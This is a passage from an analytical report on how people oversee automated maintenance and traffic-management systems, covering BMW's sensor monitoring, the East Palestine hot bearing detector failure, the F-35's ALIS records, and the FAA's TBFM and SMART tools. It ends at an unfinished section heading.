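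Sensors fail too. Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed analysts at two large process companies in northern Sweden and at an international equipment supplier. One of the analysts' main requests was for fewer false alarms, particularly those caused by faulty sensors and cables. Drift, in which a sensor's readings gradually become wrong, is harder to notice than a fault that sets off an alarm. If a temperature sensor reads a little lower each month, an overheating motor can continue to look healthy. The interviews do not show how common drift is, but a plant can guard against it only by checking sensors against a separate measurement.

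### Ignored alarms and abandoned inspections

The monitoring systems that Löwenmark and colleagues describe mostly apply rules, not AI. Analysts set limits for each component, for instance on a particular vibration frequency, and the system raises an alarm when a reading exceeds its limit. These systems detect most faults, but analysts consider fewer than 20% of the alarms informative.

Staff may start to dismiss such alarms, but the study does not measure whether they do. It reports that the alarms create extra work and leave less time to investigate the causes of faults. The operators in *From Benchmarks to Production* had a similar problem, so their new software ranked deviations in a daily report to let experts begin with the most serious. The experts said this made their work more efficient, but they could still miss a real fault if it was ranked near the bottom.

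Plants may also trust a system too much. BMW presents predictive maintenance as a replacement for maintenance at regular intervals, and in Munich friction sensors replaced visual checks of the welding tongs. An employee looking at a tong might also see a cracked cable or a leaking hose, which a friction sensor would not detect. Regular inspections also show whether the software is missing faults. If a plant stops them because the software raises few alarms, it loses its best way to find out whether there really are few faults.

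The evidence for this last failure is weaker than for the others. BMW's releases document the change in practice but no resulting harm, and the research on automation bias comes from other kinds of work. As a precaution, a plant could keep inspecting a random sample of machines that the software rates as healthy. This would supply the missing count of false negatives at modest cost.

### What employers must do

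The EU's 2009 directive on work equipment requires employers to keep machines safe throughout their working life. Competent people must periodically inspect equipment that could become dangerous as it deteriorates, and the employer must keep the results. These duties apply however the employer decides when to carry out maintenance, and whether or not the EU AI Act treats the monitoring software as high-risk.

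Germany's ordinance on industrial safety puts the directive into effect for plants such as Munich and Regensburg. Employers set the inspection intervals for much factory equipment based on a risk assessment, but the ordinance sets maximum intervals for some dangerous equipment, including cranes and pressure vessels. Employers therefore have some freedom to use sensor data when planning inspections, but they must still carry out inspections the law requires, even when the risk score is low. They would also find it hard to justify longer intervals with a model built to prevent production stoppages and never tested on failures that injure people.

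US law is less uniform. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and specific rules cover certain machines. Owners of mechanical power presses, for example, must inspect them regularly and keep records. A separate rule requires employers to isolate machines from their energy sources during servicing to protect technicians.

BMW's published safeguards mainly concern how people respond to a warning. At Regensburg, heat maps use colours to distinguish types of abnormality, and a technician deals with the fault. Factory Genius, a BMW assistant based on a large language model, suggests solutions after equipment fails. Torka explains in *Just ask Factory Genius!* that it searches manuals, internal fault reports and shift logs and links to its sources. A technician can check a suggestion before acting on it, though someone in a hurry may read only the summary.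 None of these measures would reveal a fault that the monitoring software missed. BMW's releases do not describe separate thresholds for dangerous equipment or regular tests for missed faults.

### What accident records leave out

Nobody can tell from standard accident statistics how often predictive maintenance software has contributed to factory injuries. In the United States, employers must report a work-related death within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. EU countries send Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, data on accidents that keep a worker off work for more than three days. The standard codes describe the injury, the event and the equipment involved, such as a broken machine part, but have no entry for software that rated the part as healthy or for a planner who postponed its repair.

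If a conveyor collapsed after such an error, the statistics would therefore show an ordinary conveyor accident. A written description or court papers might mention the software, but only if an investigator knew about it and asked for its records. Breakdowns that hurt nobody usually leave no public record. Britain requires employers to report certain dangerous occurrences, such as the collapse of lifting equipment, even when nobody is injured, but a typical assembly-line stoppage would not qualify.

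The shortage of known cases thus reflects how failures are reported and is not evidence that the systems are safe. BMW's figures cover minutes of production, not injuries or near misses, so they do not show whether the systems are safe either. Whenever a machine fails dangerously, an employer could fill much of this oversight gap by saving the forecast, the threshold and any decision to delay a repair. Without that record, a careful investigator may be unable to tell whether the sensor, the model or the planner was at fault. Maintenance failures are better documented on railways and military aircraft because outside investigators had access to the records.

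## Two investigated maintenance failures: the East Palestine bearing and the F-35's records

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Trackside detectors had measured the bearing 11 times in the last 120 miles, but only the last reading set off an alarm in the cab. The system had let a real fault through, which is a false negative. American F-35 fighter squadrons dealt with false positives. Their logistics software, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), signalled that aircraft should stay on the ground when they were fit to fly.

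Like BMW's system, both of these used data to determine whether a machine needed attention, but neither case happened in a factory and both systems were largely rule-based. The detectors compared temperatures with fixed limits, and ALIS checked for a valid electronic record for each part.

### How a trackside detector judges a bearing

A bearing lets a railway axle turn freely. When its inner parts start to rub, friction heats the bearing and breaks down the lubricant. Eventually the bearing seizes, the end of the axle fails and the car derails. To catch overheating early, railways install hot bearing detectors, trackside infrared sensors that measure the temperature of the bearings at both ends of every axle as a train passes. The system subtracts the air temperature from each reading. A healthy bearing is typically 20 to 25°F warmer than the air, according to the US rail safety regulator,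 the Federal Railroad Administration, in its report on the East Palestine derailment, *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024).

Norfolk Southern had set these limits:

| Reading | Alert | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200°F (111°C) above air temperature | Critical | Train crew, by radio, and the monitoring desk |
| 170–200°F (94–111°C) above air temperature | Non-critical | Monitoring desk only |
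| 115°F (64°C) hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle | Non-critical | Monitoring desk only |
| A rising trend, or a spike between two detectors | Non-critical | Monitoring desk only |

Among non-critical alerts, code 853 meant that readings from several detectors showed a bearing getting hotter, and it required an inspection. Code 953 meant a single spike and required no inspection. After a 953 alert, the analyst at the desk had to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the network operations centre. The procedures set no deadline for these steps and had no provision for passing the alert to someone else if the analyst failed to respond.

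### From Salem to East Palestine

The nine readings up to the town of Sebring ranged from 21 to 44°F above air temperature. Most were a little high for a healthy bearing, but none was near a limit. The bearing's temperature rose quickly after Sebring.

| Time (pm) | Place | Above air temperature | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 | Sebring | 38°F (21°C) | No alert |
| 8:13 | Salem | 103°F (57°C) | Code 953 alert to the desk; a security camera filmed fire and sparks |
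| 8:46 | New Waterford | No reading | A security camera filmed the bearing glowing |
| 8:52 | East Palestine | 253°F (141°C) | Critical alarm to the crew and the desk |
| 8:54 | East Palestine | – | The train derailed |

At Salem, the software registered the jump of 65°F since Sebring. The crew heard no warning because radio warnings went out only above 200°F. The alert went to a single analyst, who was working a 12-hour shift from home and watching alerts from the whole Norfolk Southern network. The analyst told investigators that they had been occupied with three critical alarms on other trains and had not noticed the Salem alert. Norfolk Southern did not own the security cameras and had no access to their footage before the derailment.

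The train ran another 39 minutes before reaching the next detector. The alarm sounded in the cab at 8:53:19, when the engineer was already braking for a red signal, and the train derailed about a minute later. Thirty-eight cars left the track, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials, and a fire broke out. About 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days. Nobody died, but Norfolk Southern later reported 24 minor injuries from inhaling fumes.

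A more attentive analyst might not have prevented the derailment, because the procedures did not require the train to stop after a 953 alert. They did tell the analyst to talk to the crew, who might have stopped and would then have found a burning bearing. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that a rule to stop and inspect might have revealed the fault in time, and that having only one analyst on duty may have contributed to the missed alert. Whether such a rule is practical depends on how many 953 alerts a railway receives and how many of those precede a failure, but the agency's report gives neither figure.

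### Why the Salem detector read too low

The detectors at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine all worked as intended when the regulator, the railway and the manufacturer tested them, although a reading of 103°F above air temperature seems far too low for a bearing that was visibly on fire.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, explained the difference in its 2024 final report, concluding that the design of hot bearing detectors makes them likely to give misleadingly low temperatures. Friction produces heat inside the bearing, but an infrared sensor measures only part of the outer surface, and only for a moment as the wheel rolls past. The surface takes time to warm up, so when a bearing fails quickly, the reading lags behind the damage. NTSB officials also said the Salem detector had not recorded the true temperature,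 according to the Pittsburgh television station WPXI.

A calibration test would not reveal this problem, because it checks only whether the sensor measures surface heat correctly, not whether surface heat is a good proxy for the bearing's condition. Billing codes were a similar proxy for sepsis. Acoustic bearing detectors, which are also placed beside the track, pick up the noise of a damaged bearing and can reveal a defect before the bearing overheats. American railways had installed them in only a few places.

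### Who answered for the derailment

The Federal Railroad Administration found no fault with the crew's training, working hours or qualifications. It identified the monitoring desk's procedures and staffing as possible contributing causes, and did not blame the analyst personally. That puts the responsibility on Norfolk Southern, which chose the limits, wrote the procedures and set the desk's staffing.

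The railway paid mainly through settlements. It agreed to pay $600 million to resolve claims by residents and businesses, without admitting liability. A separate settlement of more than $310 million with the federal government, announced in May 2024, included a $15 million civil penalty for water pollution. These payments largely addressed the consequences of the derailment, not the missed alert. Federal law also bars people suing for damages from using the Federal Railroad Administration's accident report as evidence.

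No federal rule covered trackside bearing detectors, so a railway could decide how far apart to place them, when they should raise an alarm and what staff should do next. The NTSB recommended that the regulator research suitable alarm limits and spacing, then make binding rules on how railways use the detectors and respond to their alerts.

The investigation also lost some evidence. The NTSB asked for locomotive video from when the train passed over the last four detectors, but the railway had put the locomotives back into service and new recordings had overwritten the old ones. This broke no rule, but in July 2023 the Federal Railroad Administration wrote to the largest railways to say it expected them to keep such recordings until investigators had reviewed them.

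### Would the new limits have caught the bearing?

Within weeks of the derailment, the large US railways agreed to stop and inspect trains when a detector read 170°F above air temperature. Since 1 July 2025, the industry's trade body, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), has required a car to come out of service at a detector reading of 170°F instead of 200°F, if staff confirm that the bearing is hotter than others. A car must also come out if a bearing is 95°F hotter than the one at the other end of its axle.

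Neither limit would have stopped the train at Salem. The reading there was 103°F, well below 170°F. If the bearing at the other end of the axle was healthy, and so 20 to 25°F above air temperature, the difference between the two was only about 80°F. A much lower limit would have caught the fault, but the AAR warns of excessive false positives, because sound bearings can get very hot in sunny weather. That is a fair objection to a low fixed limit, but it is less persuasive against a rule based on sudden change, since sunshine is unlikely to heat one bearing by 65°F in 26 minutes without also heating the others.

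The six largest freight railways each used to apply only their own rules for spotting a bearing that was getting hotter. All six now also use a common algorithm and share its alerts, which should catch some faults that one company's rules would miss. But Norfolk Southern's own rules did flag the bearing at Salem. That alert went to an overloaded desk, and a better algorithm would not have helped if its alert had gone there too. The AAR's summary does not specify how quickly staff must respond to a shared alert or when they must stop the train.

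Closer spacing might have made more difference. The Salem and East Palestine detectors are 19 miles apart. A detector 15 miles after Salem would have stood almost exactly where the New Waterford camera filmed the bearing glowing, about eight minutes before the derailment. If the measured temperature rose evenly between Salem and East Palestine, that detector would have read about 220°F and alerted the crew. But a failing bearing may heat up faster towards the end. If so, the reading at New Waterford would have been lower, and whether the train stopped could have depended on the cut in the alert threshold from 200°F to 170°F.

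The AAR reports that railways have installed hundreds of new hot bearing detectors. They are also adding inspection portals, which photograph passing cars from all sides and use AI to flag possible defects for an expert to review. A portal may detect a cracked or missing part, but an ordinary photograph will not show friction inside a bearing.

### The unfinished federal rules

The NTSB wanted binding rules because a railway can relax a voluntary limit when it becomes expensive. Congress has considered such rules since 2023. A Senate committee approved the Railway Safety Act that year, but the full Congress did not pass it before the term ended, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*.

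The proposal returned in May 2026, when the House transportation committee added a version of it to a large transport funding bill. Townhall, a conservative outlet, reports in *Remember the Train Derailment in East Palestine?* (2026) that the act would require detectors every 15 miles instead of the current 25, and raise the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to as much as $10 million. The 25-mile figure can only describe common practice, since the regulator did not set a distance. *Rail Safety Bill Clears Key Hurdle*, from the campaign newsletter The MAHA Report, adds that the large railways would have to set up a confidential system for staff to report close calls. Such a system could reveal missed alerts that did not end in an accident.

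Railways object to the cost and to provisions that have little to do with the derailment. In FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*, the AAR's president, Ian Jefferies, calls many of the provisions extraneous mandates with no proven safety benefit. The committee's chairman, Sam Graves, criticized the requirement for two-person crews more narrowly, pointing out that the East Palestine train had three people in the cab. He is right that an extra crew member would not have helped, because the crew learned of the problem only a minute before the derailment. His objection does not apply to the detector provisions, which would address that delay.

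The two sides also disagree about whether railways are getting safer. The AAR reports that the train accident rate fell by 14% in a year and that 2025 set safety records. In *Three years after Norfolk Southern train disaster, finish job on rail safety*, Allison (2026), an East Palestine resident, writes that the derailment rate per million train miles has not improved. The two claims are based on different measures and perhaps different periods. Neither separates bearing failures from other accidents, so neither shows whether the new alarm limits work.

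Allison also reports that NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy wrote to the House committee before the vote about safety recommendations still awaiting action by regulators and railways. The bill's prospects then worsened in the Senate in late July 2026, almost three and a half years after the derailment. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026), in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, report that Shelley Moore Capito, chair of the Senate's environment and public works committee, was leaning against attaching the measure to any temporary extension of transport funding.

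### How ALIS grounded serviceable aircraft

The F-35 is a stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin, which also developed ALIS. The software supports mission planning, maintenance, training and spare parts supply. Many of the aircraft's parts need an electronic record of their history, which maintainers use to check, for example, how long a part has been in service. If that record is missing or wrong, ALIS may signal that the whole aircraft should not fly.

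The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited five US sites that operate the F-35. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) reports that inaccurate or missing data sometimes led ALIS to ground flight-ready aircraft. In testimony to Congress that July, GAO said users at all five sites found that part records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. Maintainers often knew that the part was safe and correctly fitted, but the software could not confirm this without the record.

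Small error rates can have large effects in a system like this. Suppose an aircraft has 500 parts with electronic records, each record has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, and a single faulty record is enough to ground the aircraft. The chance that ALIS grounds a perfectly sound aircraft is then

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would reduce that chance to about 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and real errors may cluster in particular aircraft or batches of parts. But the example shows why records that are 99.9% correct may still not be good enough.

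Grounding an aircraft when a record is missing is a reasonable precaution, because a part of unknown age could be close to failure. With TriageGO, by contrast, a gap in the medical history can make a patient look healthier than they are. The precaution becomes a burden when missing records are common and most of the parts affected are fine.

### Workarounds, hours and overrides

To clear a false grounding, maintainers had to reconstruct the part's history and create a new digital record. Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who ran the F-35 programme, told lawmakers in July 2020 that this work took time away from scheduled maintenance and made human error more likely, according to ASDNews' *Defense Department Improves 'Ready for Issue' Rate for F-35* (2020).

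Crews at one of the five sites estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year manually tracking information that ALIS should have captured, according to GAO findings reported in Bloomberg's *F-35’s $17 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says*. That is full-time work for roughly three to five people. Crews at one location had up to 400 problems a week with inaccurate or missing records, though Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that they had none in some weeks of the same six months in 2019. Both figures come from users' own accounts at single sites, so they can't be reliably extrapolated to the whole fleet.

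Some of the problems began with the supplier. Bloomberg's *Air Crews Balk at Lockheed F-35 Parts That Aren’t Ready to Use* describes maintainers working extra hours because Lockheed kept delivering parts that were not ready to install. Even a physically sound part could count as unready if it lacked a usable electronic record. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general estimated that such parts had cost the Defense Department up to $303 million in labour since 2015. Lockheed agreed the following year to compensate the government with about $70 million in work and investment, according to press reports at the time.

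Squadron leaders could also fly the aircraft anyway. GAO found that they sometimes did so to meet mission requirements, and thereby assumed the operational risk. Unlike the East Palestine crew, they had the information in time and the authority to act on it. They were probably right to fly in most cases, given how often the records were wrong. But after many false groundings, a commander may dismiss a warning about a part that really has exceeded its safe life. No crash has been publicly linked to such a decision. If one occurred, the commander who approved the flight would be easier to blame than whoever supplied the faulty record.

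GAO's evidence from five sites shows that the problem was widespread. But nobody knew how many flights the false groundings had prevented, because the Defense Department had not measured how ALIS affected the fleet's readiness.

### From ALIS to ODIN

In 2014, GAO recommended that the department measure ALIS's performance, but by 2020 the department still had no process for doing so. In its 2020 report, GAO recommended that the department develop a way to track the software's effect on readiness and a redesign strategy that set out goals, risks and costs. The department agreed with both recommendations, but GAO cannot order an agency to carry them out. GAO also suggested that Congress make performance measurement compulsory.

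In January 2020 the Pentagon announced a successor to ALIS, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), and planned to have it fully in use by the end of 2022, but missed that date. The Pentagon upgraded ALIS in stages rather than replacing it all at once, and by February 2026 GAO was describing ALIS as renamed ODIN. The new name alone does not mean that the old data problems have gone.

Officials said in 2020 that, alongside the redesign, they were improving the accuracy, tracking and transmission of electronic part records within ALIS to reduce maintenance workarounds. According to the redesign strategy, which followed in November 2021, ALIS still could not collect measures of its effect on the fleet's performance.

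In April 2026, the department gave GAO evidence of a process for measuring ODIN's performance. The process includes targets tied to users' needs, such as how quickly they can complete certain maintenance tasks, and tracks how the software affects the share of aircraft able to fly missions. GAO closed its recommendations as implemented, 12 years after first asking for performance measures. Congress had not passed the requirement that GAO suggested.

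Although closing a recommendation means that the department now has a process, it does not mean that ODIN has met its targets. The fleet's readiness is still poor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* describes a June 2026 review that found only about one in four F-35s could carry out all their missions at any given time in fiscal 2025, and cites software shortcomings, spare part shortages and corrosion. That figure does not show how much faulty records contribute, since an aircraft with perfect records may still be waiting for a part. A more direct measure would be the number of times ODIN grounds an aircraft that maintainers then find fit to fly, and the hours they spend clearing each case.

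## Ordering arrivals: arrival managers and the FAA's SMART

Air traffic controllers can overrule their software, much as squadron leaders could fly an F-35 that ALIS had grounded. The main American arrival manager (software that proposes a landing order) is Time Based Flow Management (TBFM). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses it in its en route centres, which control aircraft flying between airports. TBFM uses fixed calculations, not machine learning. In September 2026 the FAA also began using SMART, an AI tool that recommends changes to routes and schedules, mostly before aircraft take off. The FAA both runs US air traffic control and regulates aviation, so it oversees systems that it also uses.

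### From a predicted time to an instruction

TBFM schedules aircraft to reach a chosen point at set times, according to the FAA's *Section 25. Time‐Based Flow Management (TBFM)*, part of its rules for air traffic facilities. The process has five steps:

1. The software predicts when each aircraft will reach the point, using its position, its flight plan and wind forecasts. The point may be the runway or a meter fix, a place on the way into the airspace around the airport.
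2. It puts the aircraft in order, normally the order in which it expects them to arrive. Traffic managers, who look after the overall flow and not individual aircraft, can move a flight up or down.
3. It gives each aircraft a scheduled time that leaves the required gap behind the one in front. An aircraft that already has enough room keeps its predicted time.
4. It keeps revising the schedule until the aircraft crosses the freeze horizon, a set distance or flying time from the point. After that, the scheduled time no longer changes automatically.
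5. It shows the controller how much delay the aircraft still has to absorb. The controller then slows the aircraft or sends it on a slightly longer route.

In an FAA example, three flights to Newark would all reach the edge of New York's approach airspace at 11:00. TBFM leaves the first at 11:00 and schedules the others for 11:05 and 11:10. Controllers then delay those two by assigning a slower speed or a different altitude.

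The freeze horizon involves a compromise. Controllers need a fixed time so they can plan how to absorb the delay, according to the FAA definition in Angle of Attack's *Freeze Horizon*. But the earlier the time is frozen, the older the forecast it is based on.

Controllers can absorb more delay with gentle adjustments if they start when aircraft are further out. AIN's *FAA Deploys New Time Based Air Traffic Metering System* (2013) reports that TBFM can set times for aircraft to reach points up to 400 nautical miles (740 km) from the edge of the approach airspace.

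At London Heathrow, by contrast, arriving aircraft routinely circle in one of four holding stacks until controllers call them to the runway. Since 2014, the air traffic company NATS has used an extended arrival manager to shorten the time in the stacks. When the software predicts long waits, controllers in neighbouring countries ask pilots up to about 350 nautical miles away to slow down. The aircraft then spend some of their delay at cruising height, where they burn less fuel than they would circling. Slowing aircraft down only shortens the queue, and London's controllers still decide the final order. A 2021 EU regulation requires arrival management to reach further out at 18 busy airports, including Paris Charles de Gaulle, Frankfurt and Amsterdam.

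### Four aircraft and one runway

Every aircraft leaves swirling air behind its wings. The wake of a heavy aircraft, such as a Boeing 777, can roll a smaller one that follows too closely, so the minimum gap depends on which aircraft is in front. Hamsa Balakrishnan and Bala Chandran used these values in their research on runway scheduling, where "large" means a mid-sized airliner such as a Boeing 737:

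| Aircraft in front | Heavy behind | Large behind |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 96 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Large | 60 seconds | 69 seconds |

Suppose four aircraft could all land at 11:00 and are lined up as A (heavy), B (large), C (heavy) and D (large). Landing them in that order takes 157 + 60 + 157 = 374 seconds from the first touchdown to the last. Landing both large aircraft first takes 69 + 60 + 96 = 225 seconds, which is 149 seconds less. The table shows each aircraft's delay in seconds, including under the best order that moves no aircraft more than one place.

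| Aircraft | Original order (A, B, C, D) | One place at most (B, A, D, C) | Fastest order (B, D, A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (heavy) | 0 | 60 | 129 |
| B (large) | 157 | 0 | 0 |
| C (heavy) | 217 | 277 | 225 |
| D (large) | 374 | 217 | 69 |
| Total delay | 748 | 554 | 423 |

The fastest order cuts the total delay by 43%, but the heavy aircraft wait longer. A, which was first in line, now lands more than two minutes late, while D lands five minutes earlier than before. If each heavy aircraft carries 300 passengers and each large one 150, the total delay to passengers falls by only 19%.

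The example also overstates what a busy airport would gain over a whole day, because a large aircraft eventually follows each pair of heavy ones, which adds a gap of 157 seconds. If the same mix kept arriving, strictly alternating heavy and large aircraft would allow about 33 landings an hour, and landing them in pairs would allow about 38. The gain is still useful, but it depends on the aircraft being available at the right moment. If the four aircraft were due a minute apart and could not speed up, the regrouped order would finish 38 seconds sooner but raise the total delay from 388 to 456 seconds, because A would have to wait for D to arrive.

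In 1976 Roger Dear, a researcher at MIT, proposed constrained position shifting, which limits how many places an aircraft can move from its original position. Without a limit, a heavy aircraft could wait a very long time. Placing it between two large ones adds 148 seconds to the sequence (60 + 157 − 69), but placing it last adds only 60. A program that minimised total time would therefore postpone it again whenever another large aircraft joined the queue.

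The limit also reduces controllers' work. To change the order, they must get one aircraft past another by altering speeds, heights or routes, and give instructions to both pilots. In the example, the fastest order requires three overtakings, while the order under the one-place limit requires two and saves about two-thirds as much time. TBFM mostly keeps aircraft in their predicted order, which gives up some runway capacity but makes the sequence easier to carry out and to defend to airlines.

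### How controllers used TBFM

Between 2010 and 2013, the FAA upgraded its previous arrival manager to TBFM at all 20 en route centres that then handled high-altitude traffic. *FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools* (2015), an audit by the US transport department's Office of Inspector General, reported that the FAA had spent over 15 years and $675 million on such tools, but that controllers' use of TBFM was "fragmented and inconsistent". At three of the facilities the auditors visited, the system was running with nobody assigned to manage it.

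The auditors attributed this mainly to how the FAA had introduced the tool. Controllers had received little training in a method that changed how they worked, and facilities had no clear guidance on when to use it. Managers at three of seven en route centres were concerned that coordination with neighbouring centres wasn't working. Coordination matters because one centre's arrival schedule may require the next centre to slow the aircraft. The tool also had long-standing reliability problems, although controllers had told the FAA they needed accurate and predictable arrival times.

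The benefits were uncertain too. At Houston, the research organisation MITRE expected new descent procedures, which TBFM supports, to save airlines $6.1 million a year in fuel. MITRE also found that TBFM might be adding delays, but left the cost of those delays out of the calculation. The FAA had no adequate metrics of its own to show whether TBFM was helping.

The FAA had already planned a national policy for the system, but publication had slipped from June to December 2015. Avionics Today's *FAA to Publish National TBFM Policy in December* (2015) reported that the FAA gave the December date in its response to the audit. In December, the FAA issued definitions and responsibilities in *Notice 7210.890 TBFM* (2015). Under current rules, facilities must use TBFM as much as feasible instead of miles-in-trail, the older method of keeping a fixed distance between aircraft. The FAA's *Section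 1. General* requires controllers to meet the scheduled times to within one minute, unless a local directive makes an exception. Keeping aircraft safely apart always takes priority. A controller who cannot meet a time must coordinate with supervisors and neighbouring facilities.

The schedule thus falls between advice and an order. Facilities must monitor whether controllers meet the times, and log and justify cases in which they cannot use TBFM. Those records could show how often controllers depart from the schedule and whether they were right to, but the FAA's rules for TBFM do not require facilities to publish them. The 2015 audit is still useful evidence of what can go wrong, but it is too old to describe current use.

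### Bad predictions and manual skill

Small errors in the wind forecast can use up the one-minute tolerance. An aircraft 150 nautical miles from its meter fix, moving over the ground at 450 knots, will arrive in 20 minutes. If the headwind is 20 knots stronger than forecast, it will arrive 56 seconds late. That is almost as long as the minimum gap between two large aircraft, so the controller may have to delay the next aircraft as well.

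According to the FAA's rules, TBFM's predictions also become less accurate when controllers turn an aircraft away from its expected route or traffic managers change the sequence. The delay countdown on the controller's screen may then jump, and controllers can fall back on spacing those aircraft by miles or minutes until it settles. This failure is more visible than that of a hospital's sepsis model, because the controller can see both the jump and the aircraft on the screen, whereas nurses get no signal when the model misses a patient.

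The fallback works only if controllers can still sequence traffic without the schedule. Little direct evidence exists on whether arrival managers weaken this skill. In 2015 facilities used the tool so inconsistently that many controllers probably still practised regularly without it. Loss of skill is a more reasonable concern now that the rules favour TBFM, particularly for controllers who have never worked without it. Regular practice with the schedule switched off, in a simulator or in light traffic, would reveal any loss of skill before an outage did.

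### What SMART predicts

On 22 June 2026, the FAA announced a contract with Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, for two linked systems. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will replace the ageing software that the FAA's national Command Center in Virginia uses to balance traffic against capacity. SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories, adds AI forecasts and recommendations. The 12-year contract is worth nearly $876 million, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. That sum covers both systems, though press reports sometimes present it as the price of SMART alone.

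SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths and controller staffing. It looks for places and times with more flights than an airport or a block of airspace can handle, then suggests different routes or departure times. *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's contract announcement, says SMART will find such problems days, weeks or even months ahead. The "conflicts" in the FAA's descriptions are therefore mostly scheduling clashes, not aircraft on course to collide.

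TBFM might give a controller a time of 11:05 for an airborne flight to cross a meter fix. SMART might have recommended that morning that the flight leave 15 minutes later or go around a storm. SMART is therefore more like the FAA's ground delay programmes, which hold aircraft at their departure airports, than an arrival manager. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reported that, before the launch, an FAA official said SMART would first cover airspace at 24,000 feet and above. That is well above the approach paths where controllers line aircraft up for landing.

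The company already sells airlines a similar tool, Flyways AI, which Alaska Airlines has used since 2021 to suggest routes to its dispatchers. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, gives the airline's estimate that the tool saves tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year. These two numbers are hard to reconcile, because the FAA reports that SMART saves about 80 gallons for every 10 minutes saved, and at that rate even 10,000 hours would come to 4.8 million gallons. Alaska's experience shows that dispatchers can work with such a tool, but an airline plans its own flights, while the FAA has to divide limited airspace among competing airlines.

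### What the FAA has switched on

The FAA had planned to start in autumn 2026 and began limited operations on 21 September, around the three main airports serving Washington, DC. Shepardson reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that the FAA planned to begin by rescheduling flights cancelled because of bad weather. At the launch, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford also mentioned "subtle trajectory changes" and weather advice to the Command Center, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. Transport secretary Sean Duffy promised a slow introduction.

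On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centres, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. By then, according to agency results in Ryan's (2026) *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, staff had used SMART to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and a total saving of 30 flying hours. The FAA's summary covers only rerouted flights, so it does not show how many recommendations staff rejected or whether the reroutes delayed other aircraft. The savings are also estimates, because no one can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original path.

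Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA was still working with airlines to validate SMART, which is meant to help them choose better routes for the flight plans they submit. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that he said the expansion was happening because the industry had asked to try the tool on routes outside the capital region. This is a sensible reason to widen a trial, since congestion in Washington may begin hundreds of miles away. But when a member of Congress asked what benchmarks SMART had to meet before it expanded, Bedford named none and instead mentioned a safety officer working with the project and the tool's separation from controllers' systems.

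Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights to divert from Reagan National Airport. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around the storm. The FAA could test this claim by running SMART on the data available before the storm and comparing its advice with what happened.

Three days after the national expansion, a communications failure led the FAA to stop departures across the country for several hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026), Bedford says the failure began when a contractor installed a router in Arkansas, setting off a flood of messages that overloaded old copper lines.

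### The FAA, the union and the sceptics

The FAA's main argument is that people make every decision. Its specialists in Washington study SMART's output and send recommendations to the Command Center, which passes them to individual facilities. Managers there can accept or decline them. Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI". Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR (*Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, 2026) that "the machine never makes a decision" and that the tool serves traffic managers, not the controllers who keep aircraft apart.

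The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), has neither endorsed SMART nor rejected it. It said in a statement in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool, so it could not speak to its effect on controllers. In April its president, Nick Daniels, had welcomed the idea of managing the airspace before the day begins, while insisting that humans would separate aircraft. The union's exclusion is a weakness in the project, because the 2015 auditors had found that TBFM struggled partly because controllers were poorly prepared.

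Some critics question SMART's benefits more than its safety. Dave Riley, a retired controller, considers it a step in the right direction but doesn't think it will solve the controller shortage. Better schedules can spread traffic more evenly, but they don't fill vacant controller positions. Airlines for America, which represents the major airlines, has praised the project.

Democrats in Congress have objected more strongly. In October, 23 members of the House asked the GAO, the federal audit office that had examined ALIS, to investigate SMART's safety assessment, testing and performance standards. They also worried that the AI might "hallucinate" information. That word usually describes false statements from a language model. The FAA describes SMART as a forecasting tool, so the more obvious risk is a confident but wrong forecast. In late November, Rick Larsen, who had led the request, and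 other House Democrats wrote that they still had no substantive evidence that the FAA had validated the system before expanding it. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* adds that they cited reports of possible retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers.

### What "controllers remain responsible" leaves open

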